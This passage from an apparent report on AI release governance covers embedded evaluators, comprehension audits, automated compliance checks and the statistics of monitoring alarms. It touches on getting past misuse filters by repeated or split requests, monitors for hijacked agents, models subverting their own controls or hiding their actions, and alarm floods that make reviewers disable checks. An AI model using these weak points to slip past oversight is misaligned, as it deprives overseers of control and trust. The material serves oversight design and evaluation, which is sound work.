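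The record ends with the conditions for reopening the judgment. In its review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, METR (2026) committed to publishing another update if changes to the public version materially affected its opinions. Deciding whether a change is "material" also takes judgment, but a company can add conditions that software can check, such as a changed model fingerprint or the passing of 90 days. The deployment system can then reject an expired approval.

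### A release decision

A hypothetical developer has a model that is good at finding security flaws in software. The developer's five-member committee asks, "With these safeguards, is the added risk of serious cyberattacks low enough for a general release?"

| Subject | What software supplies | What people have to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Tests | The deployed and tested models match, and all 12 required tests have results | Whether the 12 tests cover the right dangers |
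| Capability | The model solves 34 of 50 flaw-finding tasks; its predecessor solved 21 | Whether attackers with better tools could get more out of it |
| Misuse filter | It blocks 97% of 2,000 harmful test requests and 1% of harmless ones | Whether real attackers would write similar requests |
| Account bans | The service bans an account after ten blocked requests | How easily a banned attacker could open another account |

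Even if the filter stops 97% of attempts, an attacker can get through by trying repeatedly. If each attempt has an independent 3% chance of success, an attacker has about a 26% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. Using five accounts allows 50 attempts and raises the chance to 78%. These figures are rough because real attempts aren't independent, but they suggest that a better question for the committee is how much harm one successful answer could do.

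In an interview, an engineer who built the filter says nobody has tested it on attacks split into harmless-looking requests across several conversations. Four members vote to give the model only to 200 vetted security organisations until somebody runs that test. The fifth dissents, arguing that a delay leaves most defenders without the model while attackers use rival ones. The majority replies that the 200 organisations can already repair the most widely used software.

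The committee agrees to reconsider within 60 days, or sooner if the test finishes, the model or filter changes, or someone confirms an attack that used the model. Software can check that all five members signed the record and that only the 200 organisations have access. Another committee could read the same table correctly and choose a general release.

### Embedded assessors at Anthropic and OpenAI

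An outsider can't easily review a decision like this one from published documents, so in autumn 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI began letting outside assessors work inside the companies.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) announced "employee-like" access for a METR team. Anthropic said it can't publish everything relevant to its safety work, because some of it would help malicious actors or competitors. Assessors can see that material and publish their reasoned conclusions. The team's six members have company equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reported that Anthropic can require redactions but can't veto METR's findings.

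OpenAI's arrangement is narrower. Its *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, dated 16 November, names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as assessors. The protocols cover discussions with employees, conflicts of interest and publication, among other things. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the pilot as much more restrictive. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of assessors and thought the pilot might satisfy the White House Accord, but not Altman's promise.

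Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the most detailed public terms. For six weeks from early December, Transluce's staff will examine whether OpenAI's alignment tests capture behaviour such as deception. They can use a few models, read their raw reasoning, and study selected tests and many transcripts from earlier runs. OpenAI approves the staff and decides on requests for more access, but Transluce will publish its requests and OpenAI's refusals. OpenAI covers computing costs, but Transluce accepts no payment from it.

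OpenAI can request redactions of non-public information from Transluce's report. Transluce may also publish no results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, although it will test at least one. This is a serious gap if, as Apollo Research argues, some of the worst risks arise before release. The safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full findings, so the public will depend on that committee to act on anything Transluce can't publish.

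Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a longer pilot, in which six people work at OpenAI for four months to find out whether models try to subvert their own alignment or controls, or those of their successors. Apollo may publicly explain the limits placed on its work.

These publication terms were contested. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) found that Anthropic and OpenAI had both sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, because they feared revealing trade secrets.

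Giving assessors more access does not necessarily give the public more evidence. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from Anthropic's internal report when they wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* for METR. Anthropic could veto the review but redacted nothing. In November, METR published a much deeper study of how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to the study, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, though METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk.

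An outside assessor can still judge whether redactions are reasonable. In reviewing Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) considered the scope of the redactions and whether it agreed with the company's reasons for them. An assessor can also catch wording that is true but unhelpful. Anthropic told the public in August that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR calculated from the private version of the report that one indicator implied a factor of 1.97. A script would have passed Anthropic's sentence because 1.97 is less than 2, but METR suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more.

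It is too early to say how independent these assessors will be. Even an unpaid assessor needs the company's goodwill to be invited back. Anthropic says that evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally, but its *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that there are no standards yet for evaluators' access or reporting, and no settled way to fund them.

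### Comprehension audits

Embedded access also makes it possible to examine whether a company's staff understand what they approve. Anthropic reported that its model Claude "led" 26% of the company's research and development work in August 2026, meaning that Claude completed most of a task while a person supervised and approved the result. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) argues that approval without understanding is meaningless, and proposes an oral examination to test whether staff understand.

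An auditor chooses a piece of work, such as an experiment or a change to how the company trains a model, and studies its code, results and history. The people responsible then attend a meeting, called at short notice and lasting perhaps 90 minutes, where they have to explain what the work does, why they designed it that way and how it can fail. They may use AI tools to find and display files but not to produce answers. No one person needs to know everything, as long as somebody in the group can explain each important aspect.

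Contributors need a thorough understanding of the design, the software and the process, but only good familiarity with the findings. They don't have to explain why a neural network behaves as it does beyond what is generally known in the field. The auditor grades the work as a pass, a conditional pass or a failure. A failure pauses the release of every system that depends on the work until the team fixes the problem, though the team can appeal to a review board. Repeated failures suspend the whole unit's authority to release anything.

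Bodkin and colleagues calculated how many randomly chosen pieces of work an auditor would need to examine. If a share f of the work would fail, the chance of finding at least one failure in n audits is 1 − (1 − f)^n. For a 99% chance, the auditor needs 17 audits if the failure rate is 25%, and 90 if it is 5%. Because each audit takes 90 minutes, Bodkin and colleagues suggest also targeting work that shows signs of weak human review.

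They looked for such signs in code from 224 organisations' open-source AI projects. Between early 2024 and June 2026, the number of comments human reviewers left per thousand lines fell by more than half, whether or not the code showed traces of AI use. This suggests that reviewers paid less attention, but open-source projects may differ from the leading companies, and experienced reviewers may need fewer comments.

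Staff might cram for the meeting, so the proposal relies on short notice and auditors who probe for rehearsed answers. It also calls for a rule against punishing individuals, since frightened staff would have more reason to hide what they don't know. Nobody has tried the audits at a leading AI company yet, and the grading rules are immature.

Even a good comprehension audit would only partly settle whether a model should be released, because a team could fully understand a change that makes the model more dangerous. The audit also excludes the model's inner workings, which may be where the danger lies. It is still a better test of oversight than counting approvals, and a release script can easily use its results to block any model that depends on work with an unresolved audit failure.

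### The case for computational compliance

Marino and Lane (2026), in *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation*, argue that only algorithms will be able to keep AI systems compliant at the necessary speed and scale. AI systems may contain dozens of models from different suppliers and can change daily, so an assessment may be out of date by the time an expert finishes it. Human assessment is also expensive. By one estimate they cite, complying with the AI Act could account for up to 17% of an AI system's total cost.

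The proposed system has two connected programs. The *Inspector* receives current information about an AI system and identifies any violation precisely enough for the second program, the *Mechanic*, to repair it. The Mechanic makes the repair, for example by retraining the model or removing faulty data, and calls the Inspector again. This repeats until the Inspector finds no violation. A wrong finding of compliance is especially harmful because the Mechanic then leaves the fault in place.

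Speed is a strong argument for automating assessment. A committee's careful judgment of a version the company replaced last week may be less useful than a rough automatic assessment of today's version. Encoding a judgment also makes it consistent, so two similar systems don't get different answers because different people reviewed them.

But the Inspector needs complete and accurate information, including facts about how people will use the system, and Marino and Lane call verifying information from untrusted suppliers an open problem. They also propose a benchmark for scoring such programs, which would need correct answers to score against. The law gives the correct answer for a retention period, but a group of experts would have to decide what counts as "adequate cybersecurity", so a high score on that question would show that the program agrees with those experts.

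*ComplianceAtlas* shows how well this can work on a narrow task. It collected 41 questionnaire answers about nine AI systems. A compliance specialist and an AI engineer found 37 gaps in them, such as a system whose developers measured its accuracy before launch but never afterwards. The software then had to name each gap's exact type. It scored an F1 of 0.831, against 0.533 for the best competing method. F1 combines the share of reported gaps that are real with the share of real gaps that are reported, and a perfect score is 1.

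Fixed rules handled the 68% of cases where the written evidence was clear, and a language model handled the rest. This division of labour is useful and supports the Siemens team's conclusion that people underestimate how much of their judgment can be written as rules. But the sample is small, and the software reads only what a company wrote about itself. It can detect that an answer doesn't mention monitoring, but it can't check whether the monitoring a company describes took place.

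Tools already on the market do less well. In *An Empirical Study and Assessment of EU AI Act Compliance Checkers*, Tao, Kahraman and colleagues (2026) found 45 such tools and studied 12 in detail. Most are free websites that ask about an AI system and report which duties apply to it. The team invented six systems, from a spam filter to software that reads employees' emotions, and entered them into the eight tools that use questionnaires, producing 48 reports.

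Ten of the 12 tools covered the AI Act's rules on prohibited practices and on which systems count as high-risk. Only four or five covered each of the duties for high-risk systems, such as record-keeping, human oversight and cybersecurity. Three covered assessments of the effect on fundamental rights. On average, 65% of the sentences in a report contained a hedging word such as "may" or "likely". Of 220 sentences with words like "must" or "should", 168 gave no concrete instruction.

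None of the 12 tools visibly checked whether a user's answers were complete or consistent. In one conversational tool, GPT-4o wrongly classified a system as prohibited, while GPT-5 correctly called the same system high-risk. In another exchange, a tool changed its answer from prohibited to high-risk after the user objected. Objecting can correct a wrong answer, but a company could also keep objecting until it got the answer it preferred. Tao and colleagues conclude that these tools are useful only for early orientation and may create a false sense of compliance.

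The study is weak evidence about what AI can do in principle. The team chose its tools in 2025, most of them used no AI, and the newer model corrected the older one's mistake. A capable model with access to a company's files would probably do much better. Neither this study nor *ComplianceAtlas* tested whether a program could judge if safeguards were adequate or a release was justified, so neither shows that software should replace people in making those judgments. A program might one day analyse such questions better than any committee, but somebody would still have to decide whose tolerance for risk it should apply.

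### How well people judge

The case for human judgment depends on people judging well, and the evidence that they do is mixed. Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, pooled 370 results from 106 experiments that compared people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combination did worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.23 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39). It did better than people alone, by 0.64 standard deviations.

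Combining people with an AI usually helped when the people were better at the task, but usually did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. In one experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was right 73% of the time, people 55% and the combination 69%. In another on identifying birds, people scored 81%, the AI 73% and the combination 90%. A likely explanation is that people who are good at a task can also tell when to overrule the AI. The losses occurred mainly on tasks that involved making a decision, which is what a release committee does.

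The experiments used AI systems from 2023 or earlier and mostly tasks with known answers, so the averages don't apply directly to a release decision. But they undermine the common assumption that adding a human reviewer to an automatic assessment must make it safer. For a question such as whether safeguards are adequate, nobody can look up whether people or the AI judge it better.

Experts also disagree with each other. In 1974, Robert Ashton asked 63 auditors to rate the strength of payroll controls in a set of invented cases. The average correlation between two auditors' ratings was 0.70, where 1 means the ratings rose and fell together perfectly. When auditors rated the cases again some weeks later, their new ratings correlated with their earlier ones at 0.81 on average. In 1976, Edward Joyce asked auditors how much work they would plan in response to a client's controls, and the average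 correlation between auditors was only about 0.37. Auditors apparently agreed much more about how good the controls were than about how much work to plan in response.

AI safety assessors have fewer shared standards than accountants, so they may well disagree more. In its study of Anthropic's research, METR reported that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations and that researchers at both organisations were very uncertain how to combine it.

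A company can measure this disagreement by giving the same file to two assessors who don't confer. If only one finds the safeguards adequate, the company should ask whether the assessors read the evidence differently or accept different amounts of risk. More evidence may settle a dispute about what the file shows, but someone with the authority to set the standard needs to decide how much risk is acceptable.

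It can also test its judges on related questions whose answers later become known. Before each release, committee members could estimate the chance that outsiders will get past the filter within 90 days, or that the company will have to withdraw the model. If a member gives 20 such events a 10% chance each and eight of them happen, the committee has good reason to discount that member's confidence about the next release.

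## Setting alarm thresholds when real violations are rare

When violations are rare, an automatic check that classifies 99% of events correctly can still be wrong about 99% of the events it flags. These false alarms can take up nearly all of reviewers' limited time.

### Why an accurate check raises mostly false alarms

*Precision* is the share of alarms that turn out to be real violations. It depends on the check's sensitivity s, its false-positive rate f (the share of harmless events that it flags), and the share p of all events that are violations:

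precision = sp / (sp + f(1 − p))

Suppose a company's software examines 1,000,000 actions by AI agents, of which 100 are violations. With s = 0.95 and f = 0.01, it flags 95 of the violations and 9,999 of the 999,900 harmless actions. Reviewers receive 10,094 alarms, and only 0.94% of them point to actual violations. A violation rate of 0.01% is plausible, since Anthropic reported a lower rate of misbehaviour for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1.

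Making the check more sensitive hardly raises precision. Catching all 100 violations would raise it only to 0.99%, whereas cutting the false-positive rate to 0.1% would raise it to 8.7%. Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, made this argument about software that detects break-ins to computer systems, and concluded that the false-alarm rate is what limits its performance.

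| Share of events that are violations | Precision with s = 0.95 and f = 0.01 | False-positive rate at which half the alarms are real |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 49% | 0.96% |
| 0.1% | 8.7% | 0.095% |
| 0.01% | 0.94% | 0.0095% |

To meet the limit in the last row, a check would have to flag fewer than one in 10,000 harmless actions. Proving this would be hard, because people would have to label more than 30,000 harmless actions and find that the check had flagged none of them.

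Published tests of agent monitors can show much better results than this because their test sets contain many more violations. In *StepShield* (2026), 8.1% of the agents' runs contained a violation. A language model judge caught 95.4% of these and wrongly flagged 5.6% of the other runs, so 60% of its alarms were real. Simple pattern rules caught 86% of the violations but flagged 78% of the harmless runs, so only 8.9% of their alarms were real. *StepShield* calls 8.1% a realistic rate, which is doubtful for a well-run service. If 0.01% of runs contained a violation, the same judge would raise about 590 false alarms for every real one.

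Precision also depends on what the harmless events look like. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) tested software for detecting agents that an attacker has taken over. One detector scored a random attacked run higher than a random normal run 88% of the time. But when attacks made up 2% of runs, it raised 12 false alarms for every real one. Its precision was 11.7% when all the normal runs were ordinary and 3.9% when all of them were hard to tell from attacks. A supplier who quotes a precision figure should therefore also give the violation rate and the mix of harmless cases behind it.

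A company that only wants to choose between two checks doesn't need to know the violation rate. The formula above can also be written as odds:

real alarms / false alarms = (s / f) × p / (1 − p)

Since p is the same for both checks, the one with the higher ratio of s to f has the higher precision at any violation rate. *HALLMARK* (2026) uses this to compare language models that look for invented references in research papers. If 2% of references are invented, about 24 of every 25 that GPT-5.1 flags are real. A more cautious model has better precision but finds fewer of the invented ones. The company still needs an estimate of p to predict how many alarms its reviewers will get, and *HALLMARK* says the rate of invented references is known only loosely.

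Some false alarms are still worth reviewing. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026), which used a language model to label content that broke a platform's rules, reports that experts seldom found the model's false positives innocuous. Most were borderline content just inside the rules. Reviewing such cases may therefore help show where the next violations will come from, even when the reviewer finds no violation.

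### Many checks at once

False alarms also increase with the number of checks. A company that tracks its chatbot's rate of harmful answers in 20 languages for five kinds of customer runs 100 tests a day. If each test has a 5% chance of raising an alarm when nothing is wrong, the company gets five false alarms a day on average. If the tests are independent, only about two days a year will have no false alarms.

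Real tests usually raise false alarms together, because one harmless change, such as the start of the school year, can affect many languages at once. The average is still five false alarms a day, but there may be none for a week and then 35 in one morning. False alarms from exact checks, such as comparing two fingerprints, come from faulty records and badly written rules, not from this kind of random error.

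The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the acceptable chance of a false alarm by the number of tests. To keep the chance of any false alarm at about 5% a day, the company can allow each of the 100 tests only a 0.05% chance. With this stricter threshold, it misses more real faults or finds them later. The table assumes that a measurement's daily values normally follow a bell curve, and that a fault raises them by two or three standard deviations until someone finds it.

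| Size of the fault | Detected on the first day, uncorrected | Detected on the first day, corrected | Average time to detection, uncorrected | Average time to detection, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 standard deviations | 91% | 39% | 1.1 days | 2.6 days |
| 2 standard deviations | 64% | 10% | 1.6 days | 10 days |

The correction is cheap for large faults and expensive for small ones, which would harm users for more than a week longer.

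In 1995 Yoav Benjamini and Yosef Hochberg published a less strict method, which limits the expected share of false alarms among all alarms. For each test, software calculates how likely a result at least that extreme would be if nothing were wrong, then sorts these probabilities from smallest to largest. To keep the false share at 10% on average across 100 tests, the software compares the smallest probability with 0.1%, the next with 0.2%, and so on. It then finds the last probability that is within its limit and raises an alarm for that test and all those before it. If the five smallest are 0.02%, 0.08%, 0.20%, 0.35% and 0.48%, and the rest exceed their limits, the company gets five alarms instead of the one that the Bonferroni correction would have given.

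Another option is to wait for more evidence. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* notes that acting on every signal is costly but ignoring signals makes the detector useless, and it proposes waiting-time policies for responding. If reviewers in the example of 1,000,000 actions acted only when a second, independent check also flagged the action, they would act on about 90 real alarms and 100 false ones, a precision of 47%.

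That figure is optimistic, because whatever made the first check wrong will often make the second wrong too. Waiting also helps only if the harm builds up slowly. If an agent is giving slightly careless medical advice, the second check can wait a day, but if somebody is copying the model weights, the copy may be complete before the second alarm.

### Combining and ranking exceptions

Accountants ran into exception overload as soon as they built working systems. Perols and Murthy found complaints about it in the reports on two early implementations (*Information Fusion in Continuous Assurance*, conference paper 2011, journal article 2012). In one of these, the Siemens pilot, the team let auditors switch off whole groups of controls. Perols and Murthy objected that this discards information, since the company set up each control to reveal a possible problem.

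They thought the earlier systems left too much to people. The software detected exceptions but people had to combine them, and psychological research shows that people are bad at combining many small pieces of evidence. Their proposed system has four layers. The monitoring layer detects exceptions as before. The aggregation layer groups those that concern the same employee, transaction or asset, and adds details such as how many similar exceptions occurred in the past week. The evaluation layer uses statistical models to estimate the probability that something is wrong with that employee, transaction or asset. The decision layer combines the estimates, and the system notifies an auditor if the result exceeds a threshold.

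For example, an engineer's account might read model weights at 3 a.m., from a new laptop, without a work ticket, and download more than usual. If these four alerts go to four different reviewers, each may find an innocent explanation and close the case. Grouping the alerts by account puts them in a single case, which someone should investigate immediately.

Perols and Murthy also considered what to do when nobody knows what a false alarm or a missed violation costs. The system can then show the auditor all the estimates and the details behind them without applying a threshold. It can also keep the raw exceptions available so people can look for violations the models missed.

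The design was evaluated against published guidelines for design research, which can't show how many alarms it would prevent. The models also need past examples of both normal and faulty cases. Combining several models' outputs can also lower precision. *Fusion Under Component Failure* (2026) compared a combination of detectors for AI-generated images with a single detector. If 1% of images were AI-generated, 57% of the single detector's alarms would be correct, but only 13% of the combination's would be, because the combination's false-positive rate was more than nine times as high.

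An overloaded auditor may check only a random sample of the exceptions. Jans and Hosseinpour point out that this undermines the main strength of testing every record. *Suspicion scores* are a better way to choose which exceptions to check. Each rule has a weight, and a record's score depends on the weights of all the rules it breaks. If a missing ticket counts 5 points, a new device 3 and an unusual hour 1, a record of someone reading the model weights under all three conditions scores 9 and goes to the top of the list. Freiman (2020) explains in *Essays toward the development, implementation, testing, and automation of risk-based full population auditing* that auditors then examine as many records as in a traditional sample, but these are the riskiest ones.

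Choosing the weights is the difficult part. In his 2013 dissertation, *Exceptional Exceptions*, Hussein Issa proposed setting them by surveying accounting practitioners. The right weights change as the business does, but Tojiboyev (2025), in *Rule induction from exceptions and outliers for continuous auditing*, considers it impractical to repeat such surveys regularly.

*Exception prioritization in the continuous auditing environment* (Li, Chan and Kogan, 2016) scores records using belief functions, which can leave part of the evidence from a rule undecided. One broken rule might give 0.6 support to a record being an error and leave 0.4 undecided, while another gives 0.5 support and leaves 0.5 undecided. If the rules are independent, their combined support is 1 − 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8. Auditors investigate the records with the highest scores, and the system uses their findings to revise the scores.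 It also learned 30 new rules from the errors they confirmed.

Scores can help a lot and still leave most alarms false. *Addressing the Exception Prioritization Problem in Continuous Auditing Systems With Thresholding* (Svanberg, Öhman and colleagues, 2025) cites a study of duplicate payments by an American county, in which only seven of 6,980 exceptions were real errors. Ranking cut the list to about 800, which contained four of the seven errors. A random selection of 800 would have contained fewer than one on average. But the other roughly 796 exceptions on the shorter list were false alarms, and it left out three real errors.

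### The Swedish pension board

Svanberg and colleagues replaced hand-written weights with probabilities learned from past errors. They worked with Statens Pensionsverk (SPV), the board that administers pensions for more than 1.1 million current and former Swedish government employees. About 250 employers send it monthly reports. Some employers forget to report that a person has left, and that person can stay listed as employed for years. Others report a departure that never happened. SPV's auditors had no practical way to search the whole register for these mistakes.

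The data covered 131,039 people, with more than 130 indicators, such as salary, type of contract and reasons for absence. The software needed examples of errors to learn from, so SPV's internal audit expert wrote a formula to find leaving dates that somebody had added or removed retroactively, each of which implied an earlier error. The formula found 6,538 cases, or 5% of the people in the data.

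Svanberg and colleagues used XGBoost, a popular program that builds a series of small decision trees, each correcting the mistakes of those before it. For each person, it estimates the probability that the entry is wrong. The team divided the data into ten parts, trained the program on nine and tested it on the tenth, and repeated this until they had tested it on every part.

The auditor then chooses a threshold, and the system flags every entry whose probability reaches it. In the table, "recall" means the same as sensitivity. The alarm counts are calculated from the published precision and recall, so all but the last are approximate.

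| Threshold | Alarms | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 17,600 | 26% | 70% |
| 0.20 | 9,300 | 36% | 51% |
| 0.30 | 3,600 | 53% | 29% |
| 0.40 | 2,300 | 65% | 23% |
| 0.50 | 1,612 | 73% | 18% |

At a threshold of 0.50, the system raised 1,612 alarms, of which 1,177 were real errors and 435 were false alarms. Its precision, the share of alarms that were real errors, was therefore 73%. One passage in the paper wrongly describes this as identifying 73% of errors. The system missed 82% of the known errors at that threshold, and catching 70% of all known errors would take about eleven times as many reviews.

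Svanberg and colleagues compare a threshold on suspicion scores to the volume knob on a car radio. With rules, they argue, an auditor who finds that a $50,000 limit produces 10,000 exceptions can raise it to $75,000, but can't predict how many exceptions the new limit will produce without running the system again. This overstates the difference between rules and scores, because a company can rerun a rule on last month's records in minutes.

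The more important advantage is that the program estimates probabilities, which an auditor can compare with the cost of a review. This works only if the estimates are about right, and a rough check against the published figures shows good agreement. About 12% of the entries with an estimated probability between 10% and 15% were known errors, as were about 24% of those between 20% and 25%. A company should make the same comparison before it relies on such a system.

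The system also shows which indicators raised or lowered each probability. For example, entries from one government authority were more likely to be wrong than those from another. An auditor can use this to judge how serious an error might be, or to call the authority and fix the cause.

The labels cover only errors that somebody had already found and corrected, which Svanberg and colleagues think are a small fraction of the total. Some of the 435 "false alarms" may therefore be real errors that nobody had noticed, which would make the true precision higher. Recall could be much lower for kinds of error that people never detect, because the program learned from the kinds they do detect. The study also tested the program on stored data from one register and excluded some small part-time jobs, so it doesn't show how well the program would work on new reports as employers' habits change.

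Svanberg and colleagues recommend the method only where a company has at least 1,000 labelled errors and an error rate above 1%. They advise against it below 0.5%, and consider fraud, at under 0.01%, too rare to learn from. An AI developer could probably collect 1,000 labelled examples of users getting past a filter, but it will not have that many of employees stealing model weights.

### When an alarm is worth investigating

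Svanberg and colleagues say that the threshold should ideally be where the cost of following up an exception equals the value of detecting an error, but they didn't have those figures for SPV. The rule itself is simple. Let q be the probability that an alarm is real, C the cost of a review, and L the loss from missing a real violation. Investigating costs C, and ignoring the alarm costs qL on average, so a company should investigate when

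q > C / L

If a review costs $50 and a missed violation costs $20,000, the threshold is 0.25%. Each of the 10,094 alarms in the first example has a 0.94% chance of being real, so by this rule all of them are worth investigating. The reviews would cost about $505,000 and prevent losses of $1.9 million.

This assumes that a review always recognises a violation and prevents the whole loss. If reviewers prevent only half the loss on average, the threshold doubles to 0.5%.

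The rule applies to the least likely alarm that the company investigates. In the Swedish data, 26% of alarms at a threshold of 0.10 were real, but those just above the threshold had only about a 10% chance of being real. If a review cost a fifth of the loss from a missed error, the company should raise the threshold to 0.20 and check about 9,300 alarms. It should not check all 17,600, even though 26% of them were real, because the other 8,300 would each cost more to review than they saved on average.

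A company may also have too few reviewers to follow the rule. At half an hour each, 10,094 reviews take about 5,000 hours. If the software examines 1,000,000 actions every day, that is the daily work of about 630 people. A company with fewer reviewers should rank alarms by expected loss, qL, and review those with the largest first. An alarm with a 0.5% chance of a $1 million loss (an expected loss of $5,000) should go ahead of one with a 2% chance of a $20,000 loss (an expected loss of $400), although ranking by probability alone would reverse the order.

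### Violations that are catastrophic or have never happened

The rule stops being useful when the possible loss is enormous. If a stolen model could contribute to a $100 billion disaster, a $50 review is worthwhile whenever its chance of preventing the disaster exceeds one in two billion. No software can estimate a probability that small, so in practice the company would have to review everything to follow the rule. Reviewing 1,000,000 actions a day would cost $50 million daily.

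The threshold also depends on whose losses are counted. A company that set L at SB 53's maximum penalty of $1 million would ignore any alarm with less than a 0.005% chance of being real, while people who would be hurt by a disaster would want a far lower threshold. Averages are also a poor guide here, because nobody can make up for a catastrophe by catching the next violation, as a company can with a missed duplicate payment.

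For a violation that has never happened, the company doesn't know q either. If 1,000,000 past actions contain no violation, the simplest estimate of q is zero, which would mean reviewing nothing. But the true rate could be as high as about three in a million (at 95% confidence). If a violation would cost $100 billion, the expected loss at that rate is $300,000 per action, enough to justify reviewing every action. Both estimates are consistent with the same records, so more careful statistics won't tell the company which to use.

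It is better to make the dangerous action rare and review every instance. If engineers export a complete copy of the model weights 30 times a month, the company can require a second person's approval before each export and spend $500 checking it, for a total of $15,000 a month. Nobody has to estimate the probability of theft. But the company does have to block other ways of copying the weights, or detect them with an exact rule such as "no read without a valid approval" and investigate every exception.

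Warning signs are often common enough to learn from even when catastrophes are rare. Agents may try hundreds of times a month to use permissions they don't have, and reviewers can label those attempts and use the labels to set a threshold. But a competent thief, or a model that hides what it is doing, may not produce any warning signs.

Companies also need a way to find violations that nobody has thought of. Tojiboyev describes this as a trade-off between using what auditors already know about risk and learning more. Auditors who review only exceptions to existing rules never learn which rules are missing, but spending too much time on unusual records makes them neglect known risks. Tojiboyev suggests using the errors confirmed among unusual records to add new rules to the system.

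In *Outlier Detection in Auditing*, Wei, Cho and colleagues looked for unusual records in company accounts that had no labelled errors. One of their methods measures how close each record is to similar records. Another looks for rare combinations of common values, such as an ordinary employee using an ordinary account for a type of payment they never otherwise make. An audit team examined the unusual records in one company's accounts and rated some as riskier than their suspicion scores had implied. In a second set of accounts, the researchers planted errors whose individual values all looked normal, and the methods did well at finding them.

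Most unusual records are harmless, so this kind of search has the same problem with false alarms, and the company has no known violation rate from which to calculate a threshold. It can instead have a reviewer read a fixed number of records, such as the 20 strangest access records each week. That keeps the workload predictable, but the company still can't know what share of the unknown violations it will find.

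## Keeping reviewers attentive when exceptions repeat

Even with a well-chosen threshold, reviewers get many exceptions that turn out not to matter, and after enough of these they review differently. In *Effectiveness of application of a manual for improvement of alarms management*, intensive-care nurses initially responded ineffectively to 61% of alarms, which meant they silenced the alarm, ignored it, answered late, or deactivated it without looking for the cause. In *Physicians’ Perspectives on Prescription Alerts*, 55% of physicians admitted dismissing alerts without reading them.

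People who review exceptions at an AI company can do all of this, and software also gives them quicker ways. They can close a hundred exceptions at once, approve each one out of habit, grant a standing waiver so the check stops flagging a particular case, or turn the check off.

### Fatigue, lack of time and bad alarms

*Exception fatigue* is the decline in reviewers' attention after they have seen many exceptions that proved unimportant. Reviews can also look careless for other reasons. Suppose a reviewer closes an exception about a missing approval in four seconds. The reviewer may have stopped reading such exceptions, or may have 200 more to close that day. Or the reviewer may know that a faulty tool raises this exception every time someone renews a permission, and that it has never indicated a real problem. Hiring more reviewers helps when the workload is too high, but an engineer has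 to fix the faulty tool.

*Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity* warns against equating an override (a clinician's decision to proceed despite an alert) with fatigue, since the alert may have been a duplicate or the decision justified. Clinicians' responses also depend heavily on the alert's design. *Applying Clinical Decision Support Design Best Practices*, a trial in 28 clinics, compared a vendor's standard alert with one designed with clinicians' input. Clinicians adopted the second more than twice as often, and at an interim check the standard alert had not changed any prescriptions.

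### The Australian interviews

Little research has directly examined fatigue among people who monitor company controls. *Reducing Barriers to Adoption of CCM Through Alarm Management* (Best, Singh and Halliday, 2023) reports on 2021 interviews with six experienced assurance professionals in Australia. The interviewees saw floods of alarms as a major barrier to continuous monitoring, particularly when nobody clearly understood what a test was for or why it mattered. They also wanted every test to have an owner, because people may ignore alarms that nobody owns.

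One interviewee explained how working checks get switched off. When staff widely disregard a policy, the check flags every instance, producing so many flags that somebody disables it. Disabling the check hides the failing control.

Another interviewee suggested that a company needn't pay for alarms on a control it already trusts. That is reasonable for minor controls but risky for controls on access to model weights, since a company may trust a control only because no alarm has ever gone off.

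Six interviews can show that these problems occur, but not how common they are. Best and colleagues didn't measure attention or test a remedy.

### What hospital records show

Hospitals have much better data because their software logs each alert and the clinician's response. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes* cites research in which clinicians overrode 49% to 96% of drug safety alerts. *Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support* cites a health system where 53,106 pop-up alerts a month took about 71 hours of staff time, or roughly five seconds each.

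Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, tested two explanations for such figures. Clinicians might be overloaded, getting too many alerts to tell useful ones from useless ones. Or they might become desensitised, responding less to an alert the longer they have been seeing it. The study covered 112 clinicians at health centres around New York, who received about 1.3 million reminders (for example, that a patient was due a vaccine) and 326,000 drug alerts between 2010 and 2013.

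The results mostly supported overload. Clinicians were 30% less likely to accept a reminder for each additional reminder they received per visit, and 10% less likely for every five-percentage-point rise in the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one for the same patient that year. Acceptance did not depend on how many patients or visits a clinician had. Acceptance of six newly introduced reminders did not decline over time, although Ancker and colleagues cite another study in which responses to an alert fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks.

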